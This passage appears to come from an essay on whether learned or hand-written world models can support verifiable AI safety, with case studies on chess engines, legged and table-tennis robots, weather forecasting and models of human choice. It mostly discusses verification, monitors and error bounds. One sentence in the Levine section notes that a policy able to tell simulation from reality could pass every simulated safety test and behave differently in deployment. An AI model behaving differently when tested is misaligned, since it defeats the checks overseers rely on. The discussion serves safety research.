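In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained MuZero agents on two simple control tasks and on Breakout, then used the learned models to predict how well other policies would do. The predictions got worse the more a policy differed from the one that had gathered the training data. This is a bigger problem for checking a policy than for MuZero's own search, because the search uses move probabilities that steer it towards familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. A verifier also has to consider unfamiliar actions, since a policy may do something dangerous that it seldom or never did in training.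 An exact rulebook is as reliable for unusual or bad moves as it is for good ones.

### Stockfish and Leela

The leading chess program today is Stockfish. If learning always displaced hand-written methods, a program resembling AlphaZero or MuZero would presumably lead instead. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's design, did lead for a while. It won Season 17 of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) and, according to *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020), a 200-game final on Chess.com. Stockfish took back the TCEC title in July 2020 and has won every season since, up to the one that ended in April 2026.

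In August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and in version 16.1 they removed the hand-written evaluation entirely. The search remained hand-written, with chess-specific shortcuts. One long-standing shortcut skips a line if the side to move would be doing well even after passing, because having to move is rarely a disadvantage in chess.

The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* presents this as a case against Sutton. It points out that Stockfish's developers trained a network hundreds of times smaller than the top Leela network and put it into a conventional program, which then "crushed Leela overnight". But Stockfish had already won the last TCEC final before the change by 53.5 to 46.5, as *The TCEC18 Computer Chess Superfinal* reports, and it won the next one, with the network, by only slightly more, 54.5 to 45.5. Leela was improving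 too, so Stockfish may have needed the network to stay ahead.

The gap has since grown. Stockfish beat Leela by 57.5 to 42.5 in the 2025 final. In 2026 Leela failed to reach the final, and Stockfish beat a newer program, Reckless, by 59 to 41, according to Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In January, Uski (2026) posted semifinal standings from the Chess.com championship in *LC0 at position 10-11 in current TCEC and CCC tournaments*, which showed Leela last of six. Uski complained that Leela needed about €20,000 worth of graphics cards to compete, while a €500 processor was enough for Stockfish.

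Stockfish fits Sutton's lesson better than the blog post suggests, because it relies heavily on both search and learning, the methods he recommends. On the fastest hardware, version 18 can search more than 500 million positions a second. To train the small network in version 19, the developers had a strong Leela network score hundreds of billions of positions. Much of Stockfish's ability to evaluate positions therefore comes indirectly from a program that learned chess through large-scale self-play.

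Stockfish's remaining chess knowledge doesn't fit the bitter lesson. People wrote its search shortcuts and designed its network's inputs, which include features for threatened pieces and pairs of pawns. Six years after Stockfish adopted a network, this mixture still beats the more general design and uses less computation. Its lead may not last, but it supports Nielsen's suspicion that mixtures of knowledge and computation can be best for a long time. It also shows that a program can lose one hand-written part without losing the rest.

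### The rulebook as referee

Stockfish and Leela still compute every position from hand-written rules, although MuZero showed that a strong program can plan without them. There is little reason to replace them, because working out where a bishop lands takes a few instructions and gives the right answer, while a neural network would take longer and might be wrong. A programmer can also write the rules in days, or have a language model draft them.

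MuZero still relied on the exact rules outside its search. During training, a program that implemented them listed the legal moves at the start of each search, produced the next real position and returned the result of the game. Knowledge of the rules also shaped the network's input. For chess, DeepMind gave MuZero the last 100 positions instead of the last eight so that it could predict draws correctly, because a player can claim a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

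Exact rules also make proofs possible. To prove that White can force checkmate within three moves, a program has to find a first move that works against every legal reply, and then do the same for White's later moves. A complete search using the real rules is a proof, but the same search in MuZero's learned model would not be, because the model might have missed a legal reply.

A rules program can play chess terribly and still catch every illegal move by AlphaZero. AlphaZero is a far better player, but it doesn't have a better model of what the moves do. Skill at acting is therefore different from accuracy of the world model, though the objection's third premise makes the two easy to confuse.

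However, "play only legal moves" is an easy specification to check, and "never enter a lost position" is much harder. The rules determine which positions are lost, but for most positions the calculation would take far too long. Programs rely instead on a learned evaluation, which can estimate that a position is safe but cannot prove it. So even with a perfect world model, a specification about the distant future is hard to verify.

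Hand-written rules can also contain mistakes. Version 18 of Stockfish, one of the most heavily tested game programs in the world, fixed a rare error involving threefold repetition, pins and en passant (a special pawn capture). A chess game can be drawn if the same position occurs three times, but positions count as the same only if the same moves are available, and a pinned pawn may be unable to capture en passant. Because the rule was explicit, developers could compare the code with the official wording and correct it.

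That official wording is the main reason games are the easiest case for a hand-written model. People invented chess, so its rules define the game and cannot be inaccurate the way a theory of heating water can. A program that implements them correctly is both sound and precise. Chess is also closed, since nothing off the board changes which moves are legal, and discrete, since a bishop stands on one square or another, with no measurement error. The Atari games share most of these advantages because each is itself a program, though DeepMind did not give MuZero the code. The physics simulators in which researchers train robots are also hand-written, but they can be inaccurate, for example when a real floor is more slippery than the simulated one.

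## Robotics: learned controllers trained in hand-built simulators

The laws of mechanics are well known, but to predict a robot's next step an engineer also has to estimate how much each part weighs, how slippery the floor is and how fast the motors respond. Roboticists have used hand-written models of these properties in two ways. Older walking robots used a model to compute their movements as they walked. Many newer ones learned to walk in simulations built from a model, and afterwards needed only the resulting neural network.

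### Computing movements from equations

The equations of motion of a legged robot have the form

M(q)q̈ + h(q, q̇) = τ + J(q)ᵀf

Here q lists the joint angles and the position and tilt of the body, and q̇ and q̈ are the corresponding speeds and accelerations. M describes how the mass is distributed, and h covers gravity and the effects of current motion. τ contains the motor torques, f contains the forces of the ground on the feet, and J converts those forces into their effects on the joints and body. The ground can push a foot but not pull it, and the foot slips if the sideways force on it exceeds μ times the force pressing it down, where μ depends on the floor's grip.

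A controller can search the movements that obey these equations for the one that scores best on a chosen measure, such as keeping to the desired speed with the least effort. In model predictive control, the controller plans a short way ahead, carries out the first part of the plan, and plans again from new measurements.

This search is difficult because the forces change abruptly whenever a foot lands or lifts off, and the controller has to decide where and when that should happen. Engineers therefore simplified. One popular method treats the robot as a single heavy point at a constant height z on a weightless leg. If the point is at x and the foot at p, the horizontal acceleration is

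ẍ = (g/z)(x − p)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A robot moving at speed v then comes to rest above its foot if the foot lands v√(z/g) ahead of the body. At a height of half a metre and a speed of 1 metre per second, that is about 23 centimetres. One part of the program picks the foothold in this way, another works out a path for the foot, and a third drives the joints along the path.

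Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) report in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* that such simplifications are accurate only for a narrow range of movements, so these robots accelerated slowly and kept their bodies upright. They also report that engineers spent months building and tuning each controller, and had to repeat much of the work for a new robot or even a new manoeuvre.

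### Learning to walk in a simulator

Hwangbo and colleagues tried a different approach on ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 32 kilograms. Their policy is a small neural network that receives measurements of the body and joints and returns a target angle for each of the 12 joints. A fixed formula turns each target into a torque:

torque = 50 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.1 × joint speed

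A stationary joint that is 0.2 radians short of its target gets a torque of 10 newton metres.

The network learned entirely in simulation. The simulator computed how the robot would move under these torques, and the network responded to the new state. Each attempt lasted six simulated seconds unless the robot fell. The researchers penalized the network for missing the commanded speed and for things like high torque, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to reduce the total penalty. They kept the penalties for effort low at first and raised them gradually, because the robot would have learned to stand still if they had been high from the start. Training took four hours on an ordinary PC, during which the simulated robot practised for the equivalent of nine days.

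The researchers then put the network on the real robot and compared it with the best existing controller for ANYmal, which was model-based. Both received the same series of commands.

| Average over the test | Model-based controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Error in speed | 0.231 m/s | 0.143 m/s |
| Error in turning rate | 0.278 rad/s | 0.174 rad/s |
| Torque | 11.7 Nm | 8.23 Nm |
| Mechanical power | 97.3 W | 78.1 W |

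Another policy trained in the same way made the robot run at 1.5 metres per second, up from its previous record of 1.2. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine fallen positions the researchers tested. The policies kept working for more than three months without retraining, even after the robot was given about 2 kilograms of extra weight and a motor unit with a spring three times as stiff. Four years later, *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) described a newer version of the robot that combined three learned modules to cross obstacle courses and climb onto a platform 0.9 metres high.

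This is good evidence for the objection's first premise, since engineers had developed and tuned the older controllers over years. Designing the cost functions still took about two days for walking and about a week for getting up, mainly because it was hard to express concerns such as not hitting fragile parts. But unlike MuZero, which learned its own model of the game, the ANYmal policy learned inside a model that was mostly hand-written.

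### What the simulator contains

The simulator uses the same kind of equations as the older controllers, with fewer simplifications. The extra detail is practical because simulating a movement is easier than planning one. A planner has to find torques that will produce a good movement, while a simulator only has to compute what happens next from known torques.

Hwangbo and colleagues modelled ANYmal as rigid parts connected by hinges and took the masses from the design files. For collisions, they represented the robot's shape with 41 simple bodies such as boxes, cylinders and spheres. At every time step, a contact solver computes forces that stay within the friction limit and stop the feet from sinking into the ground.

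The researchers could not write an adequate model of the motors. Each joint contains an electric motor, gears, a spring and several layers of control software, all of which add delays. An earlier hand-written model had nearly a hundred parameters. The researchers tuned a model of this kind for more than a week, but a policy trained with it fell over at the first step on the real robot. A policy trained on the assumption that motors respond instantly also fell at the first step.

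They therefore trained a second small network to predict a joint's torque from its current speed and distance from the target angle, and from the same two values 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. They collected more than a million measurements for training and testing from the real robot's 12 joints in less than four minutes. The network's typical error on held-out measurements was 0.74 newton metres, compared with 3.55 for the instant-response model. When the learned walking policies drove the robot, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74.

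Within one simulator, learning replaced the hand-written model of the motors but left the laws of mechanics hand-coded. This fits Rezende's remark that the bitter lesson applies more where knowledge is hard to express mathematically.

To deal with the remaining errors, Hwangbo and colleagues used domain randomisation, which means varying the simulator during training so that the policy doesn't depend on any one version of it. They trained on 30 versions of the robot, varying the masses of the parts by up to 15 percent and the centres of mass and joint positions by up to 2 centimetres. They also added random errors to the measured speeds, up to 0.5 radians per second for the joints.

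Domain randomisation resembles the range of 0 to 3 degrees in the tank model, because both allow for what the modeller doesn't know. But training used only 30 robots from the range, and a verifier would have to check the policy against every robot in it. The range may also have been too narrow to be sound. The researchers expected errors of up to about 20 percent in their estimates of how the robot's mass was distributed, but they varied the masses by only 15 percent. The policy still worked, so the range was adequate for walking, but it would not be adequate for a proof.

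### A table-tennis robot with a crude model of rubber

DeepMind's table-tennis robot had an even rougher model of contact. In *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis*, D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues (2024) trained 17 small networks in simulation, each for a skill such as hitting a fast forehand to the left. After each of the opponent's shots, a second layer of the program picked one network to play the return.

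Spin depends heavily on how the ball meets the rubber of the paddle. The simulator modeled the rubber as two perpendicular joints that act as a damped spring. No single setting matched the real measurements, because balls with underspin required strong damping and balls with topspin almost none. For part of the training, the researchers therefore had the simulator switch settings based on each ball's spin just before contact.

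The resulting robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played. It beat all the beginners and 55 percent of the intermediate players, but none of the more advanced ones. Skilled players noticed that it struggled with underspin, and it returned almost no balls with heavy underspin.

The simulator was a poor guide to how well each skill would do in a match. In simulation, the 13 rally skills landed the ball on the opponent's side 58 to 73 percent of the time. The skill with the best simulated rate, a fast forehand to the right, succeeded only 33 percent of the time in matches, while the one with the worst, a general-purpose forehand, succeeded 59 percent of the time. One reason was the model of the rubber, and another was that opponents played harder balls, with more underspin, than those in the simulation. The robot compensated by recording which skills worked against each opponent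 and adjusting its choices.

Ammann uses this robot as an example in her reply to the critics of guaranteed safe AI. She considers the model of the rubber good enough for its purpose but notes that it had no certified error bound. Such a bound would be a proof that, for every ball within a stated range of speeds and spins, the real rebound differs from the simulated one by no more than a stated amount. Without one, nobody can know whether the model is sound. Ammann suggests adding a run-time monitor to guard against the model's errors.

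The robot also had a hard-coded limit that kept the paddle from getting too close to the table. This limit made very low balls difficult to return, so the robot lost points. But checking the limit takes only a model of where the arm and the table are, which is much easier to write than a model of rubber. Enforcing one safety rule can therefore take a much simpler model than the simulator used for learning to play, which can itself be crude.

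### Simulators learned from video

Simulators are laborious to write by hand when a robot has to handle cloth, food or a cluttered kitchen, because someone has to describe every object and how it behaves. In 2025 and 2026, several groups built simulators that learn from video instead. In these simulators, a neural network takes recent images and an action and generates the next image. It then uses that image as input for the next step, so the simulation can continue for as long as the images stay plausible.

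Google DeepMind's Genie 3, announced in August 2025, generates a world from a text description and lets a person or an AI agent move around in it for a few minutes at 24 frames a second. Dreamer 4, which Danijar Hafner, Wilson Yan and Timothy Lillicrap presented the following month, learned a model of the video game Minecraft from recordings. An agent that had practised only inside this model found diamonds in the actual game, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

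DreamDojo (2026), built for robots by NVIDIA and its academic partners, was trained on about 44,000 hours of first-person video of people handling everyday objects. The videos don't include motor commands, so the network learned to infer a stand-in for the action from how the picture changed. The developers then adapted it to particular robots with a much smaller amount of robot data.

The developers also tested whether DreamDojo could predict how well robot policies would do. They measured the success rates of several policies in the learned simulator and on a real robot, and found a correlation of 0.995, where 1 would mean that the two sets of rates rose and fell exactly in step. This suggests that the simulator could help people choose the best of several policies. But a simulator that overstated every success rate by 20 percentage points would also have a correlation of 1, so the figure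 does not show that DreamDojo correctly predicts how often a policy will fail. The test also covered only a few policies, on tasks the developers chose.

A learned simulator also lacks the adjustable physical settings that help engineers check safety. In a hand-written simulator, an engineer can set the floor's friction to the lowest plausible value and see whether the robot stays upright. DreamDojo has no such setting, because whatever it has learned about friction is spread across its weights. It would be at level 1 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. DreamDojo is also slower, running at about 11 frames a second, or roughly real time, so one copy would need nine days to provide the practice that ANYmal got in four hours.

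### Levine's argument against substitutes

Both kinds of simulator are substitutes for a robot's own experience. The roboticist Sergey Levine, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, argues in his essay *Sporks of AGI* that such substitutes can supplement real data but cannot replace it. He also counts videos of people and demonstrations recorded with hand-held grippers as substitutes.

Levine's argument is a version of the bitter lesson applied to training data. Designers must decide how the substitute corresponds to the real robot, which builds in human knowledge. What a model learns from the substitute transfers to the robot only where the model can't tell them apart. More powerful models are better at telling them apart, so they are more likely to learn a different behaviour for each. Designers can hide the differences by withholding information from the model, but that makes it less capable.

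One reader of Levine's essay objected that tennis players develop most of their skill in drills, which are also substitutes for real matches, and then adjust to real opponents. Another thought that enough domain randomisation might reduce the bias that designers introduce. Some evidence supports them. The Chinese robot maker AGIBOT released more than 10,000 hours of simulated data with its Genie Sim 3.0 platform, and its researchers found that, under controlled conditions, such data could effectively replace real data for training.

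ANYmal is an even clearer counterexample, since it learned to walk with only four minutes of real data, all of it about the motors. But its policy received only measurements of its own body and joints, which a simulator can imitate closely. Simulated camera images can differ from real ones in many more ways that a policy could detect. The table-tennis robot falls in between. It trained only in simulation, but the balls in that simulation came from real play, which DeepMind collected over three months from more than 50 opponents. The robot was still improving when the collection stopped.

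Levine's argument also applies to safety tests. A policy that can distinguish simulation from reality could pass every test in the simulator and behave differently outside it.

### Robots in late 2026

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) presents it as the company's most capable vision-language-action model, a type of network that takes in images and instructions and outputs movements. In a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bins and sorted them into containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96 percent success rate. Another model tracked the overall job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The Chinese news report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网科技, 2026) notes that the company did not disclose the number of attempts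 or the length of the trial.

General-purpose language models can now control robots too. *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tested such models on ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. Each model had five practice attempts per task and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored attempts. All the models walked to the goal every time, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

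Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks language models first and second on an index of robot control, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. This is a strong example of Sutton's bitter lesson, although Playground adds that robots are still slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. Some of the language models' success may also depend on other controllers. Earlier in the year, Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they controlled the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised an already trained controller.

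The hand-designed walking controller is therefore the part that learning has most clearly replaced, though not everywhere. *From Hitter to Player* (2026), a paper on humanoid table tennis, cites a four-legged robot from the same year that plays the sport using model predictive control. Robots also still use the simple formula that turns target angles into torques. In *End-to-End Language-Action Model for Humanoid Whole Body Control* (2026), the learned policy sets new targets 50 times a second, and a formula like ANYmal's computes the torques 200 times a second.

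Hand-written physics remains in use mainly for training robot controllers, and video models are now competing for that role, especially for tasks with many objects. Hand-written physics can also be combined with learned models. Zhang and Xing (2026) report in *AGIBOT Launches Open-Source LLM-Driven Simulation Platform Genie Sim 3.0* that AGIBOT's platform uses a language model to generate tens of thousands of scenes within minutes, but runs them on NVIDIA's Isaac Sim, a conventional physics simulator.

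## Weather forecasting: physical equations against learned models

For decades, weather forecasters have relied on programs in which people encoded the physical laws of the atmosphere. Since 2022, neural networks trained on past weather have competed with these programs.

### How a physical forecast works

A physical forecasting program divides the atmosphere into a three-dimensional grid and stores the temperature, pressure, humidity and wind at each point. It computes how these values will change over the next few minutes, then repeats the calculation until it reaches the end of the forecast. For the eastward wind u, the equation is

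∂u/∂t = −(u ∂u/∂x + v ∂u/∂y + w ∂u/∂z) − (1/ρ) ∂p/∂x + f v + F

where v and w are the northward and upward winds. The bracket covers air arriving from elsewhere with a different speed. The next term is the push from high towards low pressure p on air of density ρ, f v is the main effect of the Earth's rotation, and F covers friction. If the pressure falls by 1 hectopascal over 100 kilometres, the pressure term alone speeds the air up by about 3 metres per second in an hour. The program estimates such slopes from the differences between neighbouring grid points.

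The grid is too coarse to represent many important processes. The Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), the physical model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has grid points 9 kilometres apart, and a thundercloud can be smaller than that. Scientists therefore add formulas that estimate the average effect of such clouds from the conditions around them. In May 2026, ECMWF revised its formulas for heavy showers, partly because the simulated rain too often stayed in one place instead of moving inland from the sea (ECMWF, 2026).

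The program also needs a starting state. No instrument measures the whole atmosphere, so forecasters use data assimilation, which combines a recent short forecast with new observations. ECMWF (2025) puts the number of observations at around 60 million, from satellites, aircraft, ships and weather stations. In simplified form, its method looks for the state x that minimises

(x − b)²/σ_b² + Σᵢ (yᵢ − Hᵢ(x))²/σᵢ²

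Here b is the short forecast, yᵢ is an observation, and each σ is the typical size of an error. Hᵢ(x) is the instrument reading expected if x were correct. The program computes it by running the physical model forward to the time of the observation. Suppose the short forecast for a town is 10 degrees, with a typical error of 2, and a thermometer there reads 12, with a typical error of 1. The best estimate is then 11.6 degrees.

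Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasters also run the model many times from slightly different states. Together, these forecasts are called an ensemble, and they show how uncertain the prediction is. ECMWF's ensemble has 50 such forecasts, and for many years the centre also ran a single, more detailed forecast called HRES.

### Learning the time step

The learned models replace the equations with a neural network. Most of them train on ERA5, a reanalysis, or reconstruction of past weather. ECMWF made it by applying data assimilation to decades of observations, which produced a complete map of the atmosphere for every hour.

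Google DeepMind's GraphCast takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago and predicts the change over the next six hours. In *GraphCast*, Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) describe each state with 227 values at each of about a million grid points. They trained the network on 39 years of ERA5 data to reduce its mean squared error, at first over a single step. Later in training, they fed its predictions back in for up to 12 steps, or three days, which improved its longer forecasts.

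A network trained on squared error learns to blur its forecasts when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a storm is equally likely to hit a town, bringing winds of 30 metres per second, or to miss it, leaving winds of 10. A forecast of 30 has a mean squared error of 200, while a forecast of 20 has only 100, even though a wind of 20 will not occur in either case.

GenCast, which DeepMind introduced a year later, avoids the blurring by producing an ensemble. According to Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2023), in *GenCast*, it starts each 12-hour step from random noise and refines it repeatedly into a plausible state of the atmosphere, given the two previous states. Different noise gives a different forecast. To score an ensemble with members xᵢ when the outcome is y, the researchers used

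average of |xᵢ − y| − ½ × average of |xᵢ − xⱼ|

where lower is better. In the storm example, an ensemble with half its members at 30 and half at 10 scores 5 whatever happens, while the single forecast of 20 scores 10.

ECMWF built its own network, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS). It trained AIFS on ERA5, much as GraphCast was trained, then continued training it on the starting states that ECMWF uses for its daily forecasts (Lang, Alexe and colleagues, 2024, *AIFS*).

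### Results against the physical models

Lam et al. and Price et al. each counted how often the network was more accurate across many targets. A target is one quantity at one height and one lead time (how far ahead the forecast looks).

| Learned model | Physical rival | Result | Time per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCast | HRES | better on 90% of 1,380 targets | under 1 minute for 10 days |
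| GenCast | ECMWF's ensemble | better on 97.4% of 1,320 targets | 8 minutes for 15 days |
| AIFS | IFS | errors about 10% lower | 2.5 minutes for 10 days |

Each network ran on a single specialised chip, while HRES took about an hour on a supercomputer. Most of GraphCast's losses were high in the stratosphere, which had little weight in its training. It won on 99.7 percent of the targets outside the two highest levels. GenCast won on 99.8 percent of targets more than 36 hours ahead. At longer lead times, AIFS forecasts were about as good as IFS forecasts made more than 12 hours later.

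Blurring explains only a little of this. When Lam and colleagues blurred both GraphCast and HRES by the amount that minimized each one's error, GraphCast still had the lower error on 88 percent of the targets. But blurring makes a forecast less useful for some purposes. Lang and colleagues found that AIFS predicted the positions of tropical cyclones better than the IFS did, but underestimated their strength.

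Record-breaking weather looked like an exception, because a network has no local example of it to learn from. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026, first released in 2025), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested GraphCast and two similar networks on values beyond anything in the 1979–2017 record for the same place and month. HRES had smaller errors for heat, cold and wind at almost all lead times, and the networks fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues replied in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October 2026) that networks trained on squared error predict an average, which mutes extremes, while HRES predicts one possible course of the weather. They instead compared ensembles on record heat over land in 2022. Depending on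 the lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the records were hotter than every member of ECMWF's physical ensemble, compared with 11 to 21 percent for GenCast's operational version and 9 to 17 percent for its successor, WeatherNext 2. The learned ensembles also did better against weather-station readings, but the physical ensemble was ahead on some measures when ERA5 was taken as the truth. The reply therefore answers much of the objection about heat, but it covers only one year and does not settle the question for record wind, cold or rain.

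### Forecasting centres in 2025 and 2026

ECMWF began using its learned model, AIFS, operationally in February 2025 and added an ensemble of 51 AIFS forecasts in July. It estimates that AIFS uses about 1,000 times less energy per forecast than the physical model. It still runs both, and ECMWF (2025) describes the physical ensemble as indispensable for fine detail and for interactions between the atmosphere and the rest of the Earth system. The learned ensemble had grid points 31 kilometres apart, compared with 9 kilometres for the physical one.

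On 12 May 2026, ECMWF upgraded both systems. The new version of AIFS also predicts ocean waves, and *Implementation of AIFS v2* (Clare, Hahner and colleagues) reports wave height errors about 10 percent lower than the physical model's. In December, ECMWF introduced an experimental version that forecasts up to six weeks ahead (Snell 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) put three new forecasting systems into operation in December 2025. Its staff made the first, AIGFS, by fine-tuning a Google DeepMind model (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *The AIGFS, AIGEFS, and Hybrid GEFS (HGEFS) Applications*). According to TechSpot, AIGFS produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes with 0.3 percent of the computing that NOAA's physical model needs, not counting training. The second system, a learned ensemble, stays accurate for 18 to 24 hours longer than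 the physical ensemble and needs 9 percent of the computing.

The third system combines the learned and physical ensembles into one with 62 members. In early tests it consistently beat both, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026). The physical model therefore still improves the combined forecast, even though it is less accurate by itself.

### Networks that learn from a physical model

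The networks also depend on physical models for their training data. ECMWF made ERA5 by running a version of its physical model inside data assimilation, so hand-written equations filled the gaps in the observations. Lam and colleagues acknowledge this and write that their approach should not be regarded as a replacement for traditional forecasting.

The networks can still outperform the physical model that helped produce their training data. Data assimilation keeps correcting that model with observations, so ERA5 stays much closer to the real weather than a ten-day forecast does. A network trained on ERA5 can therefore learn patterns that the equations don't capture. AIFS also beat the physical model on most measures when Lang and colleagues checked both against measurements from weather balloons and ground stations, so the comparisons don't depend entirely on ERA5.

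Operational networks also need a physical model every day, because it helps produce their starting state. When ECMWF prepared its 2026 upgrade, the new starting states raised the old AIFS's errors in surface temperature by up to 20 percent. The developers retrained AIFS on five months of data from the new physical model, which removed most of the problem. However, *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* (Chantry, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arctic temperature errors were still up to 30 percent larger than before the upgrade when each version was scored against its own starting states, though the difference was smaller against observations.

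An earlier IFS update changed the soil moisture in the starting states, which caused AIFS to produce blobs of rain far from any real weather system, a problem ECMWF (2026) calls "Rain Pox". Improvements to the physical model can thus make a network's forecasts worse until someone retrains it.

ECMWF is now testing whether neural networks can forecast without a physical model. Its AI-DOP system learns only from observations, with no reanalysis for training and no assimilated state to start from. According to ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026), the network reads the latest 30 hours of observations in five blocks and then predicts what instruments will measure next. After earlier research on past cases, the team built a prototype that runs daily and can produce forecasts within minutes of new observations arriving. It uses only some of the available observations and is not yet part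 of the operational service. AI-DOP shows that a learned system can forecast without a physical model, but the learned systems that forecasters rely on still depend on one.

### What anyone could prove about the weather

Learned models are now more accurate on average than physical models. This supports the objection's first premise better than the earlier precedents do, because the less accurate method was an explicit model of the physical world that experts had improved for decades. Sutton's explanation of why such methods lose fits this case less well. Physical forecasts have always become more accurate with faster computers, so human knowledge did not stop them from using computation. Their weakness, as Lam and colleagues point out, was that more historical data did not directly improve them.

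Neither physical nor learned models have a proven bound on their forecast error. The physical equations have an exact meaning, but the program approximates them on a grid, adds rough formulas for clouds and starts from an uncertain state. No forecasting centre has proved a bound on the combined error, so physical models fall short of level 4 on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale. An ensemble's range is not guaranteed to contain the actual outcome either. Even if the ensemble's 50 members were perfectly realistic, the actual temperature would be higher than all of them in about one in 51 forecasts.

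Some properties of the learned models can be proved, but they are weak. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes a final layer that keeps certain outputs within physical limits, such as no negative rainfall. These limits hold for every input, and such constraints made rain forecasts much better. But the version that produced Rain Pox had this layer, which does not prevent the model from predicting rain in the wrong place.

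A useful provable claim would be a bound on the chance of an event. For example, a crane operator might require that, in any given hour, the chance of the crane being at work during a gust above 20 metres per second is at most one in a thousand. With a world model m that returns a set of probability distributions, as in Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, the crane could work whenever

P(gust > 20) ≤ 0.001 for every starting state s in S₀ and every P in m(s)

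where S₀ contains every state of the atmosphere consistent with the observations. Nobody has to predict the gust itself, which fits David Dalrymple's remark that a safety model need not be a simulator.

The bound also does not need to be tight. Price and colleagues use the standard rule that people should prepare for an event if its probability exceeds the cost of preparing divided by the loss they would avoid. In their heatwave example, that ratio is 1 in 20, so a proof that the chance is at most 1 in 100 would justify not preparing, even if the true chance were 1 in 10,000.

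Deriving such a bound from physics would mean tracking every possible starting state and every possible error in the cloud formulas. If errors doubled every two days, they would be 32 times as large after ten days, and the bound would soon include almost any weather normal for the season, making it too wide to be useful for most purposes. A bound for the next hour is more plausible, though it would still require proved limits on the errors in the cloud formulas.

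Another method is statistical and works even for a network that nobody can interpret. Suppose the operator has 999 past forecasts and finds the largest amount by which any of them underestimated the gust. If the next error is no more likely than the others to be the largest, the chance that it exceeds that amount is at most one in a thousand. The operator can add that amount to each new forecast and stop the crane whenever the total reaches 20.

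This proof assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, instead of relying on a model of the atmosphere. Climate change can break that assumption, and so can an update to the starting states, as AIFS's temperature errors showed. The bound is also an average over all hours, so if the crane works only one hour in ten, the chance of a dangerous gust during a working hour could be as high as 1 in 100.

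## Models of people and societies

Hand-written models are at their weakest when they describe people and societies, because nobody has laws for how a person will respond to advice or an economy to a new policy that compare to the laws of physics used in weather forecasting. But the objection's second premise also requires enough data to learn from, and the amount available varies greatly between individual choices and whole economies.

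### Predicting choices in experiments

Psychologists have written many small models of how people choose. In one common experiment, a participant repeatedly picks one of two options and sees whether it pays off. The Rescorla-Wagner model gives each option a value V. After the participant picks an option and receives a reward r, the option's new value is

V + α(r − V)

where α is the learning rate. The model then predicts that the participant will pick option 1 with probability

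1 / (1 + e^(−β(V₁ − V₂)))

where β measures how consistently people choose the option they value more. Suppose both values start at 0.5, α is 0.5 and β is 2.5. If option 1 pays one point, its value rises to 0.75, and the model gives a 65 percent chance that the participant picks it next time. Anyone can read and check this model, but it covers only one kind of task.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built a learned model called Centaur to cover many tasks at once. They wrote out 160 experiments as text, including the instructions, the feedback and about 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They started with Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters unchanged and trained additional ones, 0.15 percent as many, to predict what each participant did next.

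A model's score is the average of −ln p over all choices, where p is the probability the model assigned to the choice a person actually made. Lower scores are better. A model that always assigns 80 percent to the person's actual choice scores 0.22, and one that assigns 50 percent to each of two options scores 0.69.

| Test | Centaur | Hand-written models |
|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.56 |
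| A familiar task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| A two-option task with a third option added | 0.42 | 0.98 |

With new participants, Centaur beat the hand-written models in all but one experiment. In the three-option task, the hand-written model did only slightly better than random guessing, which would score 1.10.

The comparison put the hand-written models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit them to each participant separately, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), but Binz and colleagues fitted one set of parameters to everyone. For the last two tests, the parameters also had to come from a similar experiment. Even so, Centaur's lead over such a range of tasks is good evidence for the objection's first premise.

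### Shortcuts and simulated people

Critics have questioned what Centaur learned. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) replaced the instructions for four tasks with a command to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the hand-written models did, whereas a system that followed the instructions would have answered J every time. On two of the tasks, it also outperformed those models when it received only the participant's past choices. Liu and Ding concluded that Centaur relied on superficial patterns, although its predictions were best with the original text.

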